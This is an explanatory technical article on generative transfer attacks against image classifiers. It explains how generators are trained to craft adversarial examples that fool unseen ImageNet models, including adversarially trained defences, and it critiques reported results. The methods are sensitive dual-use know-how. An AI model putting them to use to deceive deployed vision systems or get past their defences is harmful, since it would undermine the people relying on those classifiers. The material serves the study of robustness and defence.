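# Generative-model transfer attacks on image classifiers: how a trained generator crafts adversarial examples, and what it costs

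## What is a transfer attack, and where does a trained generator come in?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier labels it wrongly, though a person would hardly notice the change. The most direct way to make one is to look inside the classifier and work out which changes most increase its error. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target classifier, so they make the adversarial example on a classifier of their own and then use it against the target. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

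Most transfer attacks compute the alteration from scratch for every picture. Generative attacks instead train a second neural network, the generator, which can then alter any new picture in a single pass.

### The threat model

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ is its true label and $f$ is a classifier. The adversarial example is $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small changes to the pixels' colour values. Without a limit on $\delta$, the attacker could paste in a different picture. The usual limit is the L∞ bound, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, under which no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is usually 10 or 16 (many papers rescale the values and write 16 as 16/255). The bound applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all of them at once.

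An attacker with white-box access to a classifier has everything: architecture, weights, gradients. Black-box access is anything less. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, split black-box attacks by what the attacker can still get hold of. Score-based attacks use the classifier's numerical outputs, decision-based attacks use only its final label, and transfer-based attacks use nothing at all from it. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, set out the transfer case in full. The attacker has white-box access to a surrogate model, and for the victim model has no parameters, no gradients and no queries. There is no feedback, then, and no second try informed by the first. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which invites confusion with the target class of a targeted attack.)

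An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder. As a rough sign of this, Wang and colleagues allow the attacks in their benchmark 10 gradient steps per image when untargeted and 300 when targeted.

### The images and the classifiers

Nearly all the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Papers often test on 1,000 similar images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

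The same few families of classifier appear repeatedly. Four are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. VGG is a plain stack of 16 or 19 layers, depending on the version. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes much deeper networks trainable (ResNet-50, ResNet-152). DenseNet connects each layer to all the earlier ones in its block. Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side. Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to compute how strongly each patch should influence every other.

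### How to count a success

Two common measures of an attack are its fooling rate and its success rate. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the attack. The success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label if the attack is untargeted, or with the attacker's chosen label if it is targeted.

Suppose a victim labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. Of the 20 images it already mislabeled, 10 keep the same wrong label, 8 get a different wrong label and 2 get the right one. The label has changed on 50 + 8 + 2 = 60 images, so the fooling rate is 60%. The victim is now wrong on 50 + 10 + 8 = 68 images, so the success rate is 68%. The success rate is 50/80, or 62.5%, if it is measured only on the images the victim originally labeled correctly.

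The gap can be large. As a baseline, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, added random noise to ImageNet images at a budget of 10. The noise changed VGG-19's label on 23.59% of the images, but VGG-19 mislabelled 35.35% of the noisy images (its accuracy was 64.65%). At least 11.76% of the images must therefore have had the same wrong label before and after the noise was added.

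Definitions also vary from paper to paper. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, compute the fooling rate only over examples that fooled the surrogate, while Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, compute it over every example the attack generates. Jiang and Chen warn that the choice of which images to count can shift a success rate by whole percentage points. One solution is to test only on images that every classifier in the experiment labels correctly before the attack, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) did in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Any changed label on these images is wrong, so the two rates are equal for untargeted attacks.

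### One search per image

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to lower a loss $J(f(x), y)$, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. A gradient-optimisation attack instead holds the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

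$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether a small increase or decrease in each colour value would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value up or down by the full budget $\epsilon$. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within that budget would raise it more. Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

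The loss of a real network is not a straight line, however, so one big step often misses. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping brings any value that has moved too far from the clean image back within the budget. With $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, no value can move that far, so the clipping has no effect. A close relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), does need the clipping because it starts from a random point near the image, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out.

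I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but it can do worse than the crude single-step attack against other models, as the benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows. They made all the examples on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 and 10 steps for the iterative attacks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
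| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM is usually said to overfit. Dong and colleagues explain that attacks transfer because different classifiers learn similar boundaries between classes. The boundaries are not identical, however, so around any image there are small regions that one network misclassifies and others do not. I-FGSM greedily takes the direction that looks best at each step, and easily ends up in one of these regions. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 on an Inception-v3 surrogate, I-FGSM's success against the unseen models gradually fell.

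Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is momentum. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. In their tests, transfer was best near $\mu = 1$, where old gradients count as much as new ones. Successive steps then point in more similar directions, which helps the search move past the pockets.

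*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem by randomly varying the image, a method called input diversity (DI). Before each gradient computation, the attack either enlarges the current image to a random size and randomly pads the edges with zeros, or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability. The perturbation then has to work across many slightly different framings, which makes it harder to exploit a quirk that depends on exact pixel positions. For transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, DI raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 14.8% to 35.5%, and that of I-FGSM with momentum from 36.6% to 63.9%.

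DI became close to a default setting, but it doesn't help every surrogate. Jiang and Chen applied it at every step and averaged the success rate over four ImageNet victims. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, the rate rose from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate (one trained on adversarial examples to make it resist them), the rate fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. They tentatively suggest that resizing distorts the gradient on both kinds of surrogate, and that it helps overall only where the gradient is noisy enough to need averaging. So a comparison between a new attack and DI depends a good deal on the surrogate.

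### One search for all images

Dong and colleagues suggest thinking of crafting an adversarial example as training, with transferability as the counterpart of a model's ability to generalise. On that view, I-FGSM trains on a single image and a single surrogate, then starts over for the next image.

The alternative is to train a network to produce the adversarial examples. Baluja and Fischer (2017) described an early version in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* and compared it to artistic style transfer, where researchers had first repainted each photograph by a slow gradient search and later trained a network to do this in one pass. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, then trained generators under a fixed perturbation budget, which the earlier networks lacked.

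Side by side, the two problems look like this. The per-image attack solves, afresh for each $x$,

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and the generator attack solves, once, over a training set of $N$ images,

$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(\Pi_\epsilon(G_\theta(x_i))),\, y_i\big)$$

$G_\theta$ is the generator with weights $\theta$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips its output to within $\epsilon$ of the clean image. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen class and minimises the objective instead of maximising it. Both the per-image attack and the generator attack keep the surrogate $f$ fixed. The per-image attack backpropagates through $f$ only as far as the pixels, while the generator attack continues through the pixels to $\theta$.

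A trained generator shifts computation from the attack to an earlier training stage. Ten steps of I-FGSM take ten forward and ten backward passes through the surrogate for every image. Once trained, a generator needs only one forward pass per image, without the surrogate, its gradients or the true label. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) call this sort of attack "semi-whitebox" when the target is the same model used in training, because the attacker needs the model's internals only during training.

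The drawback is that a generator must use the same weights for every image, so for any given image it can at best match a perfect per-image search on the surrogate. This limit doesn't apply to an unseen victim. I-FGSM shows that a per-image search can do better on the surrogate but worse on other models, so a generator could outperform it there.

The word "discriminator" can mislead readers who know generative adversarial networks (GANs). In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator is a second network that learns to tell real images from the generator's, and the two networks train against each other. Naseer and colleagues use the word for their surrogate, an already trained ImageNet classifier that outputs class probabilities. Its weights are frozen, so it never learns to resist the generator. Most later papers that use the word mean the same thing. AdvGAN, the method of Xiao and colleagues, is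 an exception because it has both a GAN discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones, and a separate classifier to fool. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a GAN-style loss to their fooling loss and got worse results.

A generator trained on many images can still overfit to the surrogate. Baluja and Fischer trained generators against a single classifier, using many images of handwritten digits, to alter each image so that the classifier would label it as a chosen digit. One design succeeded 82.5% of the time on average against that classifier, but only between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time against four others. One of those four differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights, and the success rate against it was 15.7%.

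## How is the generator trained, and how does it perturb a new image?

Nearly all generator attacks use the same training loop, and differ mainly in the loss they put into it. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* sets the loop out, and Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, use almost the same one:

1. Draw a small batch of clean images $x$ from the training set.
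2. Pass them through the generator $G_\theta$. Its output has the same size as the input and may differ from it by any amount.
3. Project the output into the perturbation budget to get $x^{adv}$.
4. Pass $x^{adv}$ through the frozen surrogate $f$ and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate from the loss through the surrogate, the projection and the generator, and update only the generator's weights $\theta$.
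6. Repeat until the loss stops improving.

The attacker doesn't strictly need labelled images, since the surrogate's own prediction on the clean image can stand in for the true label.

The generator is usually the residual image-to-image network that Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei built in 2016 for style transfer. Convolutional layers shrink the image to a coarser grid, residual blocks (layers with ResNet's shortcuts) process it there, and transposed convolutions enlarge it again (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020, *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*). Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a U-Net, whose skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, but the residual network did better in most of their experiments. Several later methods kept the same design, so their architecture can't explain why some of them transfer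 better than others.

### From raw output to a legal image

The usual projection is

$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G_\theta(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

If a clean colour value is 120 and the budget is 10, the perturbed value must stay between 110 and 130. For a raw generator output of 200, the maximum of 200 and 110 is 200, and the minimum of 200 and 130 is 130, so the final value is 130. A raw output of 126 would stay unchanged, and one of 40 would become 110. The outer clip keeps the result a valid colour, so a clean value of 250 can rise only to 255, not 260.

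During training, if the raw output moves from 200 to 201, the projected value stays at 130, so the derivative is zero and the pixel passes no gradient back. Even if 115 would have fooled the surrogate better, the generator can't learn that from this pixel. It can still learn from pixels within the budget, which do pass gradients back, because it uses the same weights across the whole image. But as more pixels exceed the budget, less of the surrogate's gradient reaches $\theta$.

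Poursaeed and colleagues scale the output instead. Their generator produces the perturbation, not the finished image, and they multiply the whole perturbation by $\min(1, \epsilon/\|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty)$, where the norm is the largest change to any value. In the example, the raw change is +80. If that is the largest in the image, every change is divided by eight, so 80 becomes 10 and a change of 16 elsewhere becomes 2. Even the largest value receives a gradient, because raising it would shrink all the others. However, one extreme value can leave the rest of the image with almost no perturbation.

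*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the clipping but first blurs the raw output with a fixed filter. The stated purpose is to remove redundant fine detail, but the blur also lets the gradient reach a raw pixel whose own blurred value is clipped. Suppose the budget is 10, four neighbouring pixels all have a clean value of 120 and raw outputs of 100, 200, 100 and 100, and the filter gives each pixel a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each. The second pixel blurs to 150, which the projection cuts to 130, so no gradient returns through it. The third blurs to 125, which is within the budget, so a quarter of its gradient flows back to the second pixel's raw value.

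Another option is $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \tanh(G_\theta(x))$. Yang, Dong and colleagues prefer it to clipping in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) because it smooths the gradient, and *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) had already used it. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. With a budget of 10, a raw output of 1 gives a change of 7.6 and a raw output of 3 gives 9.95. The slope never reaches zero, but it drops from 4.2 at the first output to 0.1 at the second, so a pixel whose raw output is far too large still passes back very little gradient.

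### A new image

To attack a new image, the attacker runs the trained generator on it once, applies the same projection or scaling, and sends the result to the victim classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image for this on a 2017 graphics card. Running a generator of this kind again on the same image gives the same result, so repeating it doesn't help with a difficult image.

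### Early objectives: ATN and AdvGAN

The adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) of Baluja and Fischer had no projection into a budget. Their loss instead traded the size of the change against the success of the attack:

$$\beta\, L_2\big(x^{adv}, x\big) + L_2\big(f(x^{adv}),\ r(f(x), t)\big)$$

$L_2$ is a Euclidean-distance loss and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The function $r$ takes the classifier's output probabilities for the clean image, sets class $t$ to 1.5 times the highest probability, and rescales them all to sum to 1. If the classifier gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants "7", the target probabilities are about 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". Baluja and Fischer kept the other classes in their original order so that the image would need as little change as possible.

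The weight $\beta$ balances attack success against similarity to the original image. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the success rate of one design from 69.1% to 95.9%, but made the altered digits look less like the originals. This kind of penalty limits only the average change, so a particular image may still change a lot.

In AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues combined a fooling loss with a GAN discriminator $D$:

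$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ rewards fooling the classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))$ is the usual GAN loss. The discriminator is trained to raise it and the generator to lower it, which pushes perturbed images to look real. $\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$ penalises only perturbations whose $L_2$ norm exceeds $c$. On handwritten digits, the attack had a 91.1% success rate with only the fooling and hinge terms, and 98.3% with the full loss. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results with a GAN-style term, so its value seems to depend on the setting.

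To attack a black-box classifier, Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of it, a process called distillation. In the static version, they queried the classifier on clean images, trained the copy to match its outputs, and then trained the generator against the copy. In the dynamic version, they repeatedly updated the generator, queried the classifier on the new adversarial examples, and retrained the copy with those outputs included. Against a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the targeted attack's success rate rose from 10.3% with static distillation to 78.5% with dynamic distillation.

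Both versions query the victim, so neither is strictly a transfer attack. The static version still transferred better to the digit classifier that shared the copy's architecture (87.3% success) than to the other two (30.7% and 66.6%). Later work has mostly used AdvGAN without queries, as a weak baseline for transfer attacks. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raised AdvGAN's average success rate by 47.8 points by modifying the gradients that train the generator.

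### GAP and plain cross-entropy

Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, dropped the discriminator and enforced the budget by scaling. What remained was a loss on the surrogate's output. With $H$ for the cross-entropy, the untargeted version minimises

$$-\log H\big(f(x^{adv}),\, y\big)$$

which falls as the surrogate gives the true class $y$ less probability. An alternative picks the class that the surrogate considers least likely for the clean image, $y_{LL}$, and minimises $\log H(f(x^{adv}), y_{LL})$, so training pulls the image towards one definite wrong answer. The two performed about equally well. For a targeted attack, the chosen class $t$ replaces $y_{LL}$.

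Poursaeed and colleagues justify the logarithm only by its good results, but its effect can be calculated for a single image. Let $p$ be the surrogate's probability for the true class. The gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.10 when the surrogate is 90% sure of the right answer and 0.99 when the attack has pushed $p$ down to 1%. Taking the logarithm of the cross-entropy $H = -\log p$ divides the gradient by $H$, so the two sizes become 0.95 and 0.21. More of the training effort then goes to images that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

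GAP has two variants. The image-dependent generator takes a clean image and produces a perturbation for it. The universal variant turns a fixed pattern of random noise into a single perturbation, which the attacker adds to every image. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, built a similar universal generator at about the same time, but with a distance penalty in the loss instead of GAP's scaling.

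GAP worked well against the classifier used in training. At a perturbation budget of 10, the image-dependent version had a fooling rate of 80.8% on VGG-16 and 98.3% on Inception-v3. The universal version reached 83.7% on VGG-16, so adapting the perturbation to each image didn't always help. Adapting it helped much more in targeted attacks. Averaged over ten target classes on Inception-v3, the image-dependent version succeeded on 89.1% of images and the universal one on 52.0%.

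Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for universal perturbations, under an L2 bound of 2,000, which limits the perturbation's total Euclidean length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this bound allows a typical change of about 5 per colour value. Later papers reran GAP as a baseline, with very different results. The figures are fooling rates in per cent.

| Experiment | GAP variant and bound | ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 |
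|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | universal, L2 = 2,000 | 31.9 | 52.2 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | universal, L∞ = 10 | 70.5 | 30.3 |
| Nakka and Salzmann | image-dependent, L∞ = 10 | 93.2 | 53.5 |

ResNet-152 was the worse of the two surrogates in the original experiment but the better one in both later experiments. The variant, the bound and the amount of training data all differ between the rows, so the table can't show which of them matters most. It does show that GAP's poor early transfer wasn't inherent to its loss. Targeted transfer stayed weak. When Naseer and colleagues trained GAP on a VGG-19 surrogate, VGG-19 assigned the chosen class to 98.23% of the perturbed images, but four unseen classifiers did so for only 5.89% to 16.19%.

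### Why the plain objective does not reward transfer

The surrogate is the only classifier used to compute the fooling loss in GAP. Two perturbations could both cut the surrogate's probability for the true class to 1%, one by disrupting a texture that most classifiers rely on and the other by exploiting a quirk of the surrogate's weights. Their loss would be the same, so training does not favour the first, even though it would also fool the victim.

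Training on many images helps a little, because exploiting a quirk of the surrogate that works on only a few of them hardly lowers the average loss. But the generator can still fully satisfy the objective by exploiting a quirk that works on nearly every image and only on this surrogate. This would explain why Baluja and Fischer's generator did so badly even against a classifier that differed from the surrogate only in its starting weights.

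One remedy is to include more classifiers in the loss. When Baluja and Fischer trained a generator against three digit classifiers at once, its success rate against the two unseen ones rose from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. The classifiers probably need to differ from each other, though. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on both VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are nearly the same network, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 54.1%, compared with 52.2% for VGG-16 alone.

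Another way to improve transfer is to change what the loss measures. Nakka and Salzmann, and Naseer and colleagues, both attribute poor transfer to the loss's reliance on the surrogate's final decision, since the boundaries between classes differ from one network to the next. Hashemi and colleagues found that the early layers of different networks respond much more similarly than the later ones. They kept GAP's universal generator and its scaling, and added a loss term that rewards strong activations in the surrogate's first layer. This raised the fooling rate from 70.5% to 86.2% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, and from 30.3% to 36.3% with the two networks swapped.

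*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* still uses the surrogate's final output. Plain cross-entropy ignores how the surrogate scored the clean image, so the paper replaces it with relativistic cross-entropy, which compares the surrogate's scores for the clean and perturbed images.

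## Why does CDA compare the clean and the perturbed prediction?

Later papers call this method CDA, for Cross-Domain Attack. Its loss measures how much the generator changes the true-class score. Plain cross-entropy is the same whether the generator lowered that score or it was low to begin with.

The idea comes from GANs, where the discriminator normally scores each image separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, argued that this ignores the fact that half the images in every training batch are fake. If the fakes begin to look more real, the discriminator should give the real images a lower probability of being real. A relativistic discriminator therefore compares a real image $x_r$ with a randomly drawn fake $x_f$. It computes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(C(x_r) - C(x_f))$, where $C$ is the raw realism score, to estimate the probability that the real image is the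 more realistic of the two. CDA uses the same subtraction, but pairs each perturbed image with its own clean original and compares their scores for every class.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let $a$ be the surrogate's logits for the clean image and $a'$ its logits for the perturbed one. The two losses are

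$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p'_y, \quad p'_i = \frac{e^{a'_i}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RCE} = -\log r_y, \quad r_i = \frac{e^{a'_i - a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

and the generator's training raises whichever one the attacker chooses. The only difference is that the relativistic cross-entropy (RCE) applies the softmax to the changes in the logits.

To get the gradient, write $\log r_y$ as $(a'_y - a_y) - \log \sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}$. Differentiating by $a'_i$ gives 1 from the first part if $i$ is the true class and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ from the second. With the signs reversed, and the same steps for cross-entropy,

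$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial a'_i} = p'_i - [i = y], \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{RCE}}{\partial a'_i} = r_i - [i = y]$$

where $[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Here is an example with three classes, in which the first is correct and the attack has already changed the prediction to the second.

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit | 8 | 2 | 1 |
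| Perturbed logit | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Change | −5 | +2 | 0 |
| Gradient of CE | −0.741 | +0.705 | +0.035 |
| Gradient of RCE | −0.999 | +0.880 | +0.119 |

Both losses push the first logit down and the others up, but the relativistic one pushes harder. On the true class it does so whenever that class is the surrogate's top prediction for the clean image:

$$r_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{a'_k - a'_y}\, e^{a_y - a_k}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{a'_k - a'_y}} = p'_y$$

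because each extra factor $e^{a_y - a_k}$ is then at least 1. The gradients on the true logit have sizes $1 - r_y$ and $1 - p'_y$, so the relativistic one is at least as large.

The advantage does not always hold for images the surrogate already misclassifies, although Naseer and colleagues state that it does. If the clean logits in the example had been 2, 8 and 1, the relativistic gradient on the first logit would be −0.27, compared with −0.74 for cross-entropy. This exception disappears if the surrogate's own clean prediction serves as the label, as it must for training images without ImageNet labels.

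### What a larger gradient does not prove

The two losses differ most at the start of training. Suppose the generator has not yet changed the image, so the logits are still 8, 2 and 1. The surrogate assigns the correct class a probability of 99.7%, so the cross-entropy gradient on the true logit is only −0.003. The logit changes are all zero, so the relativistic softmax gives each class a probability of one third and the gradient is −0.667. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be −0.999, which is nearly full strength. The relativistic loss therefore gives the generator a much stronger training signal than cross-entropy on the images that the surrogate classifies most confidently.

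GAP's logarithm has much the same effect, though. It divides the gradient by the cross-entropy, which is also about 0.003 for this image, and so brings the gradient back to about −1. A loss that improves on plain cross-entropy therefore doesn't necessarily improve on GAP's.

The overall size of the gradients also matters little, because Naseer and colleagues train the generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the updates almost unchanged. The relativistic loss can still alter training by changing how much each image, or each wrong class, contributes to the gradient. At the start, cross-entropy mostly raises the score of the runner-up class, while the relativistic loss raises the scores of all the wrong classes equally.

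The relativistic loss, like GAP's objective, involves only the surrogate, so experiments are needed to show that the attack transfers to other classifiers, and a larger gradient is not evidence that it does.

The surrogate is frozen, so training can't change its logits on clean images. Naseer and colleagues therefore can't be right, as stated, that the loss also forces the surrogate to stay confident on those images. (In a relativistic GAN, the discriminator is trained too, so both scores change.) CDA's targeted loss adds the cross-entropy of the chosen class on the perturbed image to the cross-entropy of the true class on the clean image. Training can't change the second term either, so a targeted CDA generator trains on plain cross-entropy.

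### Transfer between ImageNet classifiers

In the most direct test of the relativistic loss, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against ResNet-152 on about 80,000 paintings, changing only the loss, and measured fooling rates on ImageNet images. The rate on VGG-16 was already 79.2% with cross-entropy and rose to 87.0% with the relativistic loss. VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet (a small convolutional network) showed gains of 6.9 to 8.8 percentage points. The improvement was consistent across the four classifiers, but the test covered only one surrogate and one training set.

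The paper's most striking results are in its comparisons with per-image attacks. The strongest of these attacks was TI-DIM, which Dong, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). They wanted perturbations that would still work if the image moved by a few pixels, because defended classifiers tend to rely on different parts of the image from ordinary ones. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but they showed that blurring the gradient of the unshifted image gives nearly the same result if small shifts barely change the network's response. TI-DIM combines this blur with input diversity and momentum, and DIM is the same attack without the blur.

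The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Every attack uses Inception-v3 as its surrogate, a budget of 16 and the 1,000 competition images. The per-image attacks take 10 steps. The last three victims are adversarially trained. Two are versions of Inception-v3, labelled ens3 and ens4, and the third is a version of Inception-ResNet-v2, a hybrid of the Inception and ResNet designs.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | ens3 | ens4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 (adv.) |
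|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 73.8 | 67.8 | 58.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 13.0 |
| TI-DIM | 75.2 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 |
| CDA, paintings | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 64.8 |
| CDA, paintings, smoothed | 98.5 | 97.6 | 93.6 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| CDA, ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 36.4 |
| CDA, ImageNet, smoothed | 95.4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 68.9 |

The paintings generator beat TI-DIM by an average of 31.6 points on the ordinary victim models and, with smoothing, by 37.9 points on the adversarially trained models. The paper reports these as "absolute" gains of 46.6% and 86.5%, but those are relative increases. Dong, Pang and colleagues count any misclassification as a success, while Naseer and colleagues call their figures both success rates and fooling rates. The two measures may therefore not match exactly, but the gaps are too wide for that to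 explain them.

Using more surrogates narrows the gap. When Dong, Pang and colleagues ran TI-DIM against four surrogate classifiers at once, it reached 84.8%, 82.7% and 78.0% on the three adversarially trained victims, about the same as the smoothed paintings generator reached with one surrogate.

### Smoothing and early stopping

The smoothed rows show results with a three-pixel-wide Gaussian blur applied to the generator's raw output before the projection. The blur makes the attack slightly weaker on ordinary classifiers and much stronger on adversarially trained ones. A wider blur weakened the attack on both, because it left little fine structure for the projection to keep.

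Longer training also made the generator's perturbations work better on an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 but worse on the adversarially trained version. Naseer and colleagues observed that early perturbations are smooth and later ones have strong local patterns. They argue that a generator trained against an ordinary classifier gradually comes to produce the kind of perturbation that defended models were adversarially trained to resist. They therefore trained for ten passes through the paintings to attack ordinary classifiers, and stopped early to attack defended ones. An attacker who can't query the victim would have to choose the stopping point using a defended classifier of their own.

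Without these adjustments, the advantage over TI-DIM is less reliable. A generator trained on comic-book images and used without smoothing did worse than TI-DIM on all three adversarially trained victim models (39.3%, 46.8% and 23.3%).

The error rate also depends on the test images. On 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, the smoothed paintings generator raised the error of the same three victim models by an average of 46.3 percentage points at the same budget. Nakka and Salzmann report that these models had an average error of 24.6% on the clean images, so they misclassified roughly 71% of the perturbed images, compared with 82% on the competition images.

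### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

The abstract of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers with success rates of up to about 99%. Although these training images come from other domains, the attacker still knows something about the victim's task.

The generator behind the 99% figure was trained on paintings, but its surrogate was an ImageNet classifier with the same 1,000 classes as the victim, and the victim was either the surrogate itself or a similar network. At a budget of 10, the generator trained against VGG-16 had a fooling rate of 99.6% on VGG-16 and 99.0% on VGG-19. On ResNet-152 its rate was 47.9%, lower than the 63.4% of an older universal perturbation computed on the same surrogate by iterative search.

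So the attacker doesn't need the victim's training images, but the attack is much harder without a surrogate for the victim's task. Naseer and colleagues tested this by attacking ImageNet classifiers using ChexNet as the surrogate, a DenseNet-121 that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The figures are fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10.

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
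|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |

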